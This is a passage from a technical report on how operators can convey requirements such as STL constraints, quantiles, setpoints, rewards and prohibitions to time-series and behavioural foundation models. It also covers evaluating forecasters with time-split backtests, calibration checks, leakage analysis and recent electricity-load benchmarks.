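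People also seem unlikely to spot a wrong requirement by reading it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a given set of STL constraints would guarantee that a team of robots won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Replacing the formulas with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants tended to approve the constraints they saw, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed the team to lose. They were almost equally confident either way. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) measured 65% accuracy in a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, and found that having people work through the problems actively, with or without feedback, made no significant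 difference.

The 62 participants had to judge, as a reviewer does, whether a system that meets all the requirements can still cause the harm. They were working with a grid game rather than a substation, and most of them were not engineers. Even so, an operator should not treat a reviewer's signature on a page of formulas as strong evidence that the system cannot cause the harm.

Even so, formal requirements are worth the effort, partly because writing them exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in ordinary sentences. For example, a load that is over its limit almost all the time can satisfy "any excess ends within 15 minutes" by dipping briefly every quarter of an hour, and this loophole becomes clear only when someone works out exactly which signals pass. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that illustrates a user's formula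 with plots and examples so that the user can see where it differs from what they intended and revise it. The tool's users on that project found it helpful even though they had backgrounds in logic. Reviewing signals that pass and signals that fail seems to work better than reading formulas, although nobody has yet tested this with plant operators.

A computer can also check precise requirements for contradictions. An operator might require that a 4 MWh battery recover from 20% to 80% charge within two hours and that it never charge at more than 1 MW. These requirements are each sensible but cannot both be met, because adding 2.4 MWh in two hours needs 1.2 MW. The computer would find this contradiction only if someone had also specified how power and charge are related. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) treats checking whole sets of STL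 requirements efficiently as an important open problem. It also notes that engineers usually start from ordinary language and translate by hand, and that language models can help but make errors that a person has to catch.

Learning from records answers a different part of the objection, but only partly, because past data reflect habit and convenience as well as what staff intended. A limit of 8.9 MVA in the records may be a habit that nobody needs to preserve. Conversely, if staff have run a transformer slightly above its rating every January evening for years, a program will learn that this is acceptable. Asking an engineer about distinguishing cases can separate some habits from intentions, because the engineer can say, for example, that 9.5 MVA for an hour would have been fine. But the engineer can judge only the signals on the screen. The designers of the water alarm could have labelled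 any number of pressure records correctly without thinking of a closed valve, and they would have had no flow measurements to look at that might have reminded them. The hazard analysis therefore has to come first, to establish which signals to record, and learned requirements are best used to challenge its results.

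## Conveying the intent to the model

None of the pretrained models described so far accepts an STL formula as input, so an operator who has written requirements in STL has to convey the intent in other ways. With a forecaster, the operator can choose the context, the covariates, the quantile to act on, and the loss used in any further training. With a controller, the operator can supply a setpoint, a goal state, a demonstration or a reward function.

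### Context and covariates

The operator's choice of context determines which past the forecast will resemble. Suppose a factory closed for two weeks in August and the operator wants a forecast for September. With three weeks of context, two thirds of the readings come from an idle plant. They lower the average that the model uses to rescale the series, so the forecast for the first working days will probably be too low. A longer context reduces this effect. If the model accepts missing-value flags, the operator can also mark the two weeks as missing. But removing every stretch that looks abnormal will sometimes remove the first signs of a fault.

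Covariates can convey facts about the future, such as a planned outage, but the model still has to infer from the context how an outage affects the load. If the context includes three earlier outages, each with a drop of 2 MW, a flag for the next one can produce a similar drop in the forecast. If it includes none, the flag is a row of zeros with a single 1 at the end, and the model cannot infer from the context what the 1 means. Covariates therefore work worst for rare events, which are often the ones an operator most wants to warn about. The operator can check whether the flag had any effect by running the forecast with and without it.

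### The choice of quantile

Choosing a quantile is the most exact way to account for how serious an error is. It leaves the model unchanged and only determines which of its outputs the operator uses.

Suppose a utility buys power a day ahead, and each megawatt it forecasts too low costs nine times as much as each megawatt it forecasts too high. The training loss for the 0.9 quantile weights the two errors in the same ratio, so the same reasoning applies: raising the forecast pays until the probability of a load below it reaches 0.9, and the cheapest forecast is the 0.9 quantile. In general:

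q = cost of forecasting too low / (cost of forecasting too low + cost of forecasting too high)

The rule holds only if the model's 0.9 quantile is calibrated, meaning that the actual load has a 90% probability of falling at or below it. Suppose the load is normally distributed around 500 MW with a standard deviation of 10 MW, but the model's quantiles are spread as if the standard deviation were 5 MW.

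| What the utility buys | Amount (MW) | Chance that the load is higher | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median | 500.0 | 50% | 39.9 |
| The model's 0.9 quantile | 506.4 | 26% | 22.2 |
| The true 0.9 quantile | 512.8 | 10% | 17.5 |

Using the miscalibrated quantile is much better than using the median, but it costs the utility 26% more than using the true quantile. To buy the right amount, the utility would have to use this model's 0.995 quantile, which is higher than any quantile that even Chronos-2 provides.

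Being right on average is not enough either. Suppose one day in ten is hot, and the load stays below the forecast on 95% of ordinary days but only 45% of hot days. The yearly average is 90%, but the utility buys slightly too much on ordinary days and far too little on hot days.

The available quantiles also limit the cost ratios an operator can express. TimesFM-3 and Moirai 2.0 stop at the 0.9 quantile, so the largest ratio they can handle directly is nine to one. Chronos-2 stops at 0.99, which allows 99 to one. If an overload costs a thousand times as much as spare capacity, the operator needs the 0.999 quantile. The rule also assumes that cost grows in proportion to the error. If a transformer trips at its limit, the cost is the same however far the load exceeds it, so the operator has to set an acceptable probability of a trip instead.

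### The loss used in further training

An operator who fine-tunes a forecaster on the plant's own data can give some errors more weight. The effect depends on whether the weight is based on something known in advance or on the outcome. Weekday afternoons are known in advance, so giving them extra weight makes the training concentrate on those hours without changing what the 0.9 quantile means.

Giving extra weight to high outcomes in the loss changes what the quantile means. Suppose the load exceeds 10 MVA in 10% of hours, and the operator multiplies the loss by five in those hours. They then carry 0.5 of a total weight of 1.4. Training moves the output labelled 0.9 to the level that the load exceeds in hours carrying a tenth of the total weight, or 0.14. Since each of these hours counts five times, they make up 2.8% of all hours, so the output is the 0.972 quantile. The operator may have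 wanted this caution, but anyone who later applies the cost rule to that output will buy too much.

Both kinds of weighting make serious errors rarer on data like the training data, but neither rules them out on a new input.

### From a task to a behaviour

Behavioural foundation models accept a much wider range of tasks. In these models, a *state* is a description of the controlled system at one moment, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. A *policy* is a rule that chooses a command in each state, and a *reward function* r(s) gives each state s a score. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, describe how most of them turn a reward into a behaviour:

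1. During pretraining, with no task given, a network learns *features* φ(s), a list of perhaps 50 or 100 numbers that describes a state.
2. The developer also trains a family of policies, one for each *task vector* z, a list of weights as long as the list of features. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives φ(s)·z, which is itself a reward function. The policy for z aims to collect as much of this reward as possible, counting later rewards less.
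3. To make this quick, another network predicts the total of each feature that will follow a command. Multiplying these totals by z gives the command's value, and the policy chooses the command with the highest value.
4. When the operator supplies a reward function, a program scores a sample of states with it and finds the z that minimises the average of (r(s) − φ(s)·z)². This is ordinary least squares. The controller then runs the policy for that z without further training.

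The same task vector, z, can specify a goal state, a demonstration or a reward. In the common *forward-backward* design, a network called B turns any state into a vector with as many entries as z. According to *CrossBFM* (2026), z for a goal is B's output for the goal state, and z for a demonstration is the sum of B's outputs over the next few moments of the recording. For a reward, z is the sum of B's outputs over sampled states, each weighted by its reward. The program then rescales z to a standard length.

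Because of this rescaling, multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, so an operator can emphasise one part of a task only relative to the other parts. Summing over a demonstration also discards the order of its moments.

### What the features leave out

If φ(s)·z can match the reward exactly and the pretraining succeeded, the selected policy is optimal. If φ(s)·z cannot match the reward exactly, the fit omits the part of the reward that the features cannot represent, and the only sign of this is the remaining difference between r(s) and φ(s)·z.

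*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) uses one set of features that records only which zone of a grid the agent is in. The operator of a warehouse robot with similar features might want it to cross a corridor slowly, and set a reward of −10 for every corridor state faster than 1 metre per second. If one in ten of the sampled corridor states is that fast, least squares gives the whole corridor its average reward, −1, at any speed. This replaces the speed limit with a small penalty for every moment in the corridor, so a robot that has to cross it can reduce its total penalty by going faster.

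In that sample, the mean squared error over the corridor states is 9, which is large enough to notice. If only one corridor state in a thousand is fast, the error falls to 0.1, even though the features still omit the speed limit entirely. A small average error is therefore weak evidence that the features capture a rule about rare states.

Developers have tried to make the features richer. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) adds a second set of features that depends on the first, which seems to give finer spatial precision. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* that under one simple training method, the features of different states become more alike, which shrinks the range of rewards they can represent. They added a training term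 to keep the features diverse. An operator can't tell from the number of features alone how much a model can represent.

In theory, a forward-backward model can represent any reward function, and *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the model's error bound therefore has no separate term for the reward. But the bound does have a term for the two networks' errors in reproducing where each policy goes, and in a test on a grid of 104 states, the total error was about the same for the different kinds of model. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) points out that the forward-backward method can also be seen as fitting the reward to learned features. In practice, then, an operator should expect some loss from these models too.

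### Fitting the task vector better

Even with good features, least squares can select a poor policy. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* that the fitted z can be far from the best z the model contains. They also note that the policy it selects may enter states that were rare in the pretraining data, where the model's estimates are unreliable.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, published in October, separate two sources of error. One is the difference between the real reward and the reconstructed one. The other is the difference between the states that the selected policy visits and those that the best policy would visit. They prove that the reward lost is at most

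(total difference in visits) × (largest reward error in any state)

If either factor is zero, the loss is zero, so a badly reconstructed reward does no harm if it still leads to the right behaviour. The second factor is the *largest* error, whereas least squares minimises an average. In the corridor example, the largest error stays close to 10 however rare the fast states are.

Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy would visit, so Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, instead divides the sampled states into those with high and low rewards. Starting from the least-squares answer, it adjusts z to widen the gap between the two groups' reconstructed rewards while staying close to that answer. This takes around a second. On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks with five kinds of features, BLS raised the average success rate from 28.7% to 35.1%. Two older methods, which also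 used 20 practice episodes per task, reached 20.8% and 27.7%. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) introduced one of them, which trains a small extra network to correct for the part of the reward that the fit missed.

The gains were not uniform. With forward-backward features, BLS lowered success on one maze task from 51.5% to 45.7%. On tasks where most states earn some reward, it improved 18 of 20 control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, though most of these gains were smaller. For an operator, the most useful result may be that a model with more features can follow a reward much less well if it is still fitted by least squares. On one maze task, least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features and 9.2% with 500, while BLS stayed near 80% or above.

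BLS is clearly better than least squares, but it changes only z. If no feature records speed, no choice of z will make the robot slow down. The selected policy also usually fails, with a success rate of 35%.

### Inferring a task by interaction

Sometimes there is no formula for the reward, and the score becomes known only after the system has acted. Bagot and colleagues give direct feedback from a person and electricity prices as examples. In these cases, the model has to find z by trial and error.

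Rupf and colleagues do this with OpTI-BFM. After each step, the method updates a least-squares estimate of z and a region around it that probably contains the true value. It then picks the policy that would earn the most reward if the most favourable value in that region were correct. Within five episodes, or about 5,000 steps, it matched a baseline fitted to 50,000 scored states in tests on three simulated bodies with four tasks each. When the target speed changed during a run, the method followed it well only if it gave older observations less weight. Bagot and colleagues propose a similar method, tested so far on a 9-by-9 grid.

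These are impressive savings in data, but the approach is awkward for safety. A method that assumes untried behaviour is good will try a forbidden action unless something has already shown it to be bad, so it learns the prohibition by breaking it. On real equipment, an operator would need to set hard limits outside the model before letting it explore.

Most of these results come from simulated benchmarks. In *BFM-Zero*, however, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran a single policy on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and gave it tasks as rewards, goal poses and recorded motions. Their simulations suggest that realistic conditions affect some of these channels more than others. They compared an idealised version, which had complete information and fixed physics, with the version they could deploy, tested under varied physics. The average return on reward tasks fell by about a quarter, from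 299 to 222, while the error in following motions rose only from 1.07 to 1.10, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

### Setpoints

A setpoint is a target value for a measured quantity, such as 7.5 bar, and industrial controllers have long used them. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a behavioural foundation model also benefits from them. With only a task vector, a humanoid robot could reproduce the local pattern of a movement but still drift off its heading or step in place in front of an obstacle. They added the target heading and horizontal velocity as separate inputs, and penalised the model in training for missing them. A flag marks whether each target is in force, so the operator can distinguish a target speed of zero, which means "stop", from no target speed. They left vertical movement free so that the robot could still climb. Their final policy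 ran on a real G1 robot.

Setpoints specify exact targets for certain quantities and leave everything else unspecified. For example, a setpoint of 7.5 bar does not stop the pressure from overshooting to 8.2 bar first.

### Prohibitions

A reward function comes closest to expressing a prohibition, but it does so as a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each second at a loading bay, and its operator deducts 10 points for crossing a forbidden zone. If the shortcut through the zone saves 15 seconds, crossing it gains 5 points overall, so a policy that maximises the total will cross. The operator can raise the penalty to 1,000, but then a small relative error in fitting the penalty can exceed the whole reward for the task.

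Some prohibitions can't be written as a score for each state. For example, "Spend at most 1% of the time above the rating" is a condition on the whole behaviour. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) built a model that can search its policies for one that meets such broader objectives. In a toy environment where the agent makes one choice and then stays put, the standard model scored 0.00 on a constrained task. The new model also scored 0.00 until they added a second model to predict where each policy would lead, which raised the score to 0.65 ± 0.52 over three training runs. This shows that the search can work, but it is still far from reliable enough for use in a plant.

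Developers can also build in a prohibition during pretraining. BFM-Zero's training penalises movements that approach a joint's limits, because these can damage the robot. The penalty applies whatever task the user later gives, so it protects against a careless prompt. But a penalty discourages these movements without ruling them out, and an operator who wants a different prohibition cannot add it the same way without retraining.

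### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Precision | Can it express a prohibition? | How a misunderstanding shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Low; suggests only what is typical | No | The forecast shifts sharply when the context gets longer or shorter |
| Covariate | Exact about timing; the model infers the effect | No | The forecast is the same with and without it |
| Quantile | Exact if calibrated | No; it sets the cost of errors | Outcomes exceed it too often or too rarely |
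| Fine-tuning loss | Depends on how closely new data resemble the training data | Only as a cost | Errors or miscalibration on data held back from training |
| Setpoint | Exact for the quantity named | No | The measured value departs from the target |
| Goal state | Specifies the end point but not the route | No | A wrong end point is obvious; a bad route is visible only to someone who watches it |
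| Demonstration | Good for short movements, weaker for overall progress | No; leaving something out does not forbid it | The path departs from the recording |
| Reward function | Limited by the features and the fit | As a price, if the features can represent it | Fitting error, or bad behaviour in a trial |

For a setpoint, the operator can measure the error continuously while the system runs. Checking a quantile takes longer, because one exceeded forecast is not enough to show an error and a pattern may take weeks of outcomes to appear. A reward function can express the most, but it also makes a misunderstanding easiest to miss. The warehouse robot that hurries through the corridor earns a high score on the reconstructed reward, so an operator who monitors that score will see nothing wrong. The operator has to score trial runs with the original reward or the STL requirements instead, and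 separately check the fitting error on the states that a rule forbids.

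## Evaluating accuracy, calibration and effect on decisions

A forecast does not usually change the load, so the operator can run the model as if today were 1 March last year, compare the forecast with the load that followed, and repeat this for hundreds of other dates. But the result will be misleading if the model receives information that nobody had on those dates, or if the score averages over so many ordinary hours that the few expensive ones barely affect it.

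### Splitting the record by time

The operator should divide the record by date, not at random. Load at 3 p.m. is close to load at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m., so a random split lets a model fill gaps between known values, which is much easier than forecasting. Hertel, Nikoltchovska and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, tested models on the electricity load of Baden-Württemberg in Germany. They used data up to September 2023 for training, the next year for validation and the year after that for the final test. The validation year is useful even for a zero-shot model, which needs no training data, because the operator still has to choose the context length and the covariates. An operator who tries ten settings on the test year and reports the best one has fitted the settings to that year.

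The operator moves a cutoff date forward through the test year. At each cutoff, the model receives the data available by then and forecasts the next day or week. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 cutoffs for datasets with few series. For a plant with one or two important series, the cutoffs should probably span a whole year so that the test includes every season.

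A test that uses weather data can easily include information that was not available at the time of the forecast. Hertel and colleagues supplied reconstructed past weather as if it were a forecast, a common practice when nobody has kept the old forecasts. They note that their results are therefore an upper bound on accuracy in operation. An operator can avoid this problem by archiving each weather forecast as it arrives and testing with the archived forecasts.

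The model also needs a baseline for comparison. The usual choice is to repeat last week's values, known as Seasonal Naive, and for load it is worth trying yesterday's values too. If the operator already uses a forecast, the decision to switch should depend on how the model compares with it. In the Baden-Württemberg test, repeating the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday) gave an average error of 326 MW, and Chronos-2 reduced this to 156 MW. A transformer trained on a single year of local data reached 213 MW, but the same design with almost nine years of data reached 150 MW. The case for a zero-shot model was therefore strong only when the local record was short.

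### Scoring a forecast

An error of 20 MW is trivial for a national grid and serious for a substation. The *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) makes the two comparable:

MASE = average absolute error of the forecast / average absolute difference between past values one season apart

For hourly load, a season is usually 24 or 168 hours. If the load differs by an average of 40 MW from the same hour a week earlier, and the forecast is off by an average of 20 MW, the MASE is 0.5.

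A model can have a MASE below 1 and still do worse than repeating last week, because the denominator comes from earlier data and the test period may be calmer. In *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026), which tested models on demand in Texas, repeating last week scored between 0.59 and 0.75. The operator should score the baseline on the same dates as the model and compare the two. Shchur and colleagues do this with a skill score, which for a single task is 1 − (model's error / baseline's error).

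MASE does not measure how well a forecast states its uncertainty. The simplest check of this is *interval coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. The range from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile should contain 90% of outcomes. But coverage is also 90% if 1% of outcomes fall below the range and 9% above it, and the load then exceeds the upper limit almost twice as often as it should. An operator worried about overloads should therefore check the upper quantile separately.

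Coverage also doesn't penalise intervals that are too wide to be useful, because a range from zero to infinity covers everything. The *Winkler score* is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. Lower scores are better.

| 90% interval (MW) | Score if the load is 500 MW | Score if the load is 515 MW |
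|---|---|---|
| 490 to 510 | 20 | 120 |
| 470 to 530 | 60 | 60 |
| 400 to 600 | 200 | 200 |

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) judges the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most x, y is the actual outcome, and 1[x ≥ y] is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives 490 MW and 510 MW a 50% chance each, and the load is 500 MW. The squared difference between F(x) and 1[x ≥ y] is 0.25 from 490 to 510 MW and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is 0.25 × 20 = 5 MW. A forecast of exactly 510 MW would score 10 MW, because the CRPS of a single certain value equals its absolute error. On average, the score is lowest only when the stated distribution is the true one, so a model cannot improve its average score by overstating or understating its uncertainty.

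The CRPS is also twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels, so testers can approximate it from a model's quantiles. Shchur and colleagues use the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and divide the loss by the seasonal error used in MASE. A good score at these levels doesn't show how well the model predicts rarer extremes, such as the worst hour in a hundred.

### Rare and costly conditions

An operator should compute the same scores separately for heat waves, holidays, the days after an outage and any other condition in which errors are expensive, because accuracy can vary widely between conditions and an overall average doesn't show this. Simeone found that Chronos-2 had a MASE of 0.33 in normal summer weeks, 0.88 during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021 and 0.86 over holidays.

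These two failures call for different responses. During the storm, the grid operator cut customers off, so demand collapsed for a reason that was not visible in past values. Holidays are known in advance, but Simeone ran the model without covariates, so it was not given the holiday dates. Supplying a holiday flag helps, but Hertel and colleagues did so and still saw poor forecasts on days close to holidays, such as 7 January, the first workday after the Christmas break. They suggest adding covariates for long weekends and school holidays.

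Small groups support only weak conclusions. Suppose a test year has 20 separate hot days and the model gives a 90% interval for each day's peak. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the intervals will usually contain at least 16 of the 20 peaks. A count of 17 is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but intervals with a true coverage of 80% would also contain 17 or more peaks about two times in five. Counting all 480 hours instead of the 20 peaks adds less information than it seems to, because a forecast that is too low at 3 p.m. is usually still too low at 4 p.m.

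The operator also has to pick the hours using only information available beforehand, such as a forecast temperature above 32 °C. If the operator instead picks hours when the load turned out to be very high, the group will tend to contain hours in which chance pushed the load up, and even a perfect forecaster will look overconfident on those.

### Test series in the pretraining data

Unlike a locally trained model, a foundation model may have been pretrained on the public series used to test it. It may then have learned from the values it is supposed to forecast.

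Shchur and colleagues distinguish two ways that pretraining data can overlap with a test series. If the data included the test values, the overlap inflates the score directly. If it included only the earlier part of the series, the test values are new, but the test is not zero-shot because the developer has already trained the model on that series.

Two of the main benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, rely on developers to disclose overlap between a model's training data and the test data. GIFT-Eval flags results where the developer's account of the training data shows an overlap. In fev-bench, anyone who submits a pretrained model must state, for each task, whether its training used any part of the dataset at the same frequency. Shchur and colleagues consider self-reporting the only practical option for a public benchmark, because detecting from outside whether a model trained on a given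 series is an unsolved research problem. However, their rule does not count the same data at another frequency as leakage, so a model could train on a plant's hourly load, forecast its daily average and still count as zero-shot. Several of fev-bench's creators, including Shchur and Ansari, also developed Chronos-2.

New data are a stronger test because they do not depend on the developer disclosing what the model was trained on. If nobody published a series until after the developer released the weights, the series cannot have entered the training data through a public collection. Later models may train on it once it is public, a point Shchur and colleagues make about TIME, a benchmark built from fresh datasets. An operator's private records stay useful for longer, and readings taken next month cannot be in the training data of any model that exists today.

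The operator's own data are also better for evaluation because a model's accuracy on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on their Accuracy and Energy Consumption* (Guibert, Pasquier and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on an in-house dataset and a public Swiss weather dataset, and found that accuracy depended strongly on the dataset. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* uses two datasets to reduce the risk of contamination.

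### The 2026 electricity tests

Simeone's February benchmark used hourly demand from 2020 to 2024 in ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas. It compared seven models on a laptop without a graphics processor, using eight context lengths from one day to twelve weeks, and produced 2,352 forecasts. For day-ahead forecasts with the longest context, Moirai 2.0 had a MASE of 0.31, Chronos-Bolt (a predecessor of Chronos-2) 0.32 and Chronos-2 0.33. Repeating the previous week's demand gave a MASE of 0.75.

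Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the context. With one day of context, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 did worse than simply repeating last week's values, so an operator who has a longer record should supply it. Prophet, a popular tool that refits its parameters each time, had a MASE above 74 with one day of context and became useful only with two weeks. The test data are public and older than the models, so some of the accuracy may come from leakage into the training data.

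Za'ter and Hodge's benchmark, from April, is broader. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, cover load, wind and solar in Texas at five-minute resolution. They compare five foundation models with three transformers trained only on the Texas data and two older types of network. Their list of eight capabilities would suit most operators as a checklist:

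- zero-shot accuracy
- gains from further training on a little local data
- use of several inputs, such as weather
- forecasting several quantities at once
- accuracy at longer horizons
- transfer to sites absent from the training data
- calibration
- the effect of context length

The data are less convincing than the design. They date from 2017 and 2018, long before the models were built, so leakage is again possible. The "actual" wind and solar output was calculated from weather records rather than metered. A model that does well on it has therefore matched another model's estimate of a wind farm's output, but real turbines also break down and ice up.

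In the Cyprus study, *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas addressed leakage by testing six foundation models on recently collected data, including 17 months of hourly load from Poland's national grid in 2024 and 2025. Chronos-2's error was about 3.9% at 12 hours ahead and 6.4% at four weeks. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had errors of 14% and 19%. This gap somewhat overstates the foundation models' advantage, because none of the study's three statistical baselines simply repeats the previous day or week. Although the Polish values were new, the models may have trained on similar series, since earlier European load data are public.

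The calibration results are more worrying. Michael and colleagues used 80% intervals, which should miss 20% of outcomes, and measured how far the actual share of misses was from 20%. On Polish load, Chronos-2 was off by 17 percentage points with five days of context but only 4 with 26 days. Sundial, another foundation model, matched Chronos-2's short-range accuracy but was off by about 45 points, so roughly 65% of outcomes fell outside its intervals. On vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction, an earlier version of TimesFM was almost perfectly calibrated ten seconds ahead. An operator who checked calibration only at short range would have missed that, half an hour ahead, the model was off by 73 points, with about 93% of outcomes outside its intervals.

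The fourth study, published in July, is the most useful of these for a grid operator. In *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested three foundation models and six baselines on 200 low-voltage feeders in Germany, each serving about 36 homes on average. The data became public only after the models' release. Every four days for a year, each model forecast the next four days in 15-minute steps. Chronos-2 had a typical error of 3.8 kW, compared with 4.2 kW for the best locally trained baseline and 5.3 kW for an average of the same weekday over the past four weeks. Without weather covariates, Chronos-2's error rose to 4.8 kW, which is worse than the locally trained baseline with them.

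The table shows the share of outcomes that fell inside each model's 90% interval in the tests by Simeone and by Kaas and colleagues. TabPFN-TS is a foundation model for tabular data that can also forecast.

| Model | Texas system load | German feeders, all times | German feeders, consumption peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 93% | 81% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 86% | 62% | 43% |
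| Moirai 2.0 | 71% | not tested | not tested |

Chronos-2 did well in both, but Chronos-Bolt was nearly calibrated on a smooth system load and badly overconfident on a jumpy feeder. Some of the differences may also come from the testing software. Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 produce no 0.05 or 0.95 quantile, so the tester has to construct them. Simeone drew samples from Moirai 2.0 only between its 0.05 and 0.95 levels. If the 90% interval is the middle 90% of those samples, it would cover only about 81% of outcomes even if the model's quantiles were perfect.

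The last column is also easy to misread, because Kaas and colleagues selected the peaks by the actual load. About 16% of all readings counted as consumption peaks. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that always stated the same distribution would cover only 68% of these peaks, because the top 5% of all outcomes would lie above its interval, and they make up almost a third of the peaks. Chronos-2's 79% is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but it does show that the load is outside the stated range for about one in five peak readings.

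### From peak forecasts to cost and risk

None of these scores tells a grid company whether to act on a forecast. Kaas and colleagues propose a measure based on the fuse that protects a feeder, which tolerates a given current for a given time before it melts:

1. The operator chooses a time window and a load threshold. The study uses one hour and 40% of the feeder's highest load, because real overloads are too rare to score.
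2. A program averages both the actual and the forecast load over the window, and marks every reading at which the average exceeds the threshold.
3. *Precision* is the share of forecast peaks that really happened. Low precision means paying for unnecessary measures, such as limiting the charging of cars.
4. *Recall* is the share of actual peaks that the model forecast. Low recall means undetected overloads.

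Chronos-2's median forecast predicted consumption peaks with 79% precision and 72% recall. Using its 0.95 quantile instead raised recall to 98% but lowered precision to 38%. Combining these figures with the average number of peaks per feeder gives the following hours per day.

| Forecast used | Correct warnings | False warnings | Missed peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 quantile | 3.7 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

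Switching to the quantile avoids about one missed hour but adds about five hours of false warnings, so it is worthwhile if a missed hour costs more than about five times as much as an hour of false warnings. A company could also look for a better compromise between these two quantiles.

Kaas and colleagues combine precision and recall into a single percentage, the F1 score, partly so that managers can set targets for it. The score hides the trade-off between the two by giving them equal weight. The median scores higher (75%) than the 0.95 quantile (55%), regardless of how serious an overload would be. Among forecasts that use the 0.95 quantile, Chronos-Bolt scores highest even though its intervals were far too narrow, because its low upper quantile produces fewer false warnings. Kaas and colleagues mention that companies could weight precision and recall differently, and an operator should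 do so before comparing models.

The measure also doesn't distinguish a load just above the threshold from one far above it, and a 40% threshold tests ordinary busy hours, not overloads. The weather data came from forecasts made one to three hours ahead, so a real four-day forecast would be less accurate, especially for solar peaks.

Simeone also tries to estimate the value of forecasts, and reports that setting reserves at the forecast's 99.9th percentile needs 64% less capacity than a fixed 10% margin, at the same reliability. The result comes from one summer period, and because Chronos-Bolt's highest quantile is 0.9, the 99.9th percentile is extrapolated using a bell curve. The calculation assumes the 99.9% reliability. Confirming it would take years of data, because only one shortfall is expected every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

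### PRAGMA's undisclosed scores

Outsiders can repeat most of the electricity tests, but not the main published evaluation of a banking model. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Revolut pretrained on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The model learned to fill in hidden parts of the records, and the team then adapted it to each task, usually by training a small set of extra weights. The paper reports only changes relative to Revolut's own task-specific models, because the researchers consider the absolute scores commercially sensitive. The table gives the results for the largest version, which has a billion parameters.

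| Task | Measure | Change from the existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan defaults | Area under the precision-recall curve | +130% |
| Detecting fraud | Recall | +65% |
| Detecting fraud | Precision | +17% |
| Spotting recurring payments | F1 score | +6% |
| Predicting whether a customer will be profitable | Area under the precision-recall curve | +2% |
| Detecting money laundering | F0.5 score | −47% |

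A relative gain in recall gives a customer or regulator only a rough idea of how much fraud gets through. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so a 65% gain means the existing model caught at most 61% of fraud. But recall could have risen from 60% to 99% or from 6% to 10%, and a bank would respond very differently to those results. The improvements may well be real, since both precision and recall rose for fraud.

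The money-laundering result is the most informative in the table, because no one could have predicted it from good results on the other tasks. The F0.5 score combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision. Ostroukhov and colleagues explain that PRAGMA processes each customer's history separately, while laundering shows up in the links between accounts, which the existing model's inputs describe. They add that the existing model had plenty of training data for this task. The comparison was also a little unfair to PRAGMA, because the team trained only a simple linear classifier on its output. On fraud, the fuller adaptation improved on such a classifier by 24% in precision and 13% in recall, but a similar gain here would still leave PRAGMA far behind.

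In live use, the newest events sometimes reach the model late, so the team also tested it with recent events removed, to imitate delays close to the longest they had observed. Precision and recall for fraud fell by no more than 0.2%. Other operators could easily copy this test, since most know how late their data can arrive.

### Changing one property at a time

All these tests score a model on conditions that have already occurred. To find out what it does in other conditions, the operator has to construct them. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) do this by changing a property of the process that generates the series. Changing a single past reading is not very informative, because the change is hard to interpret.

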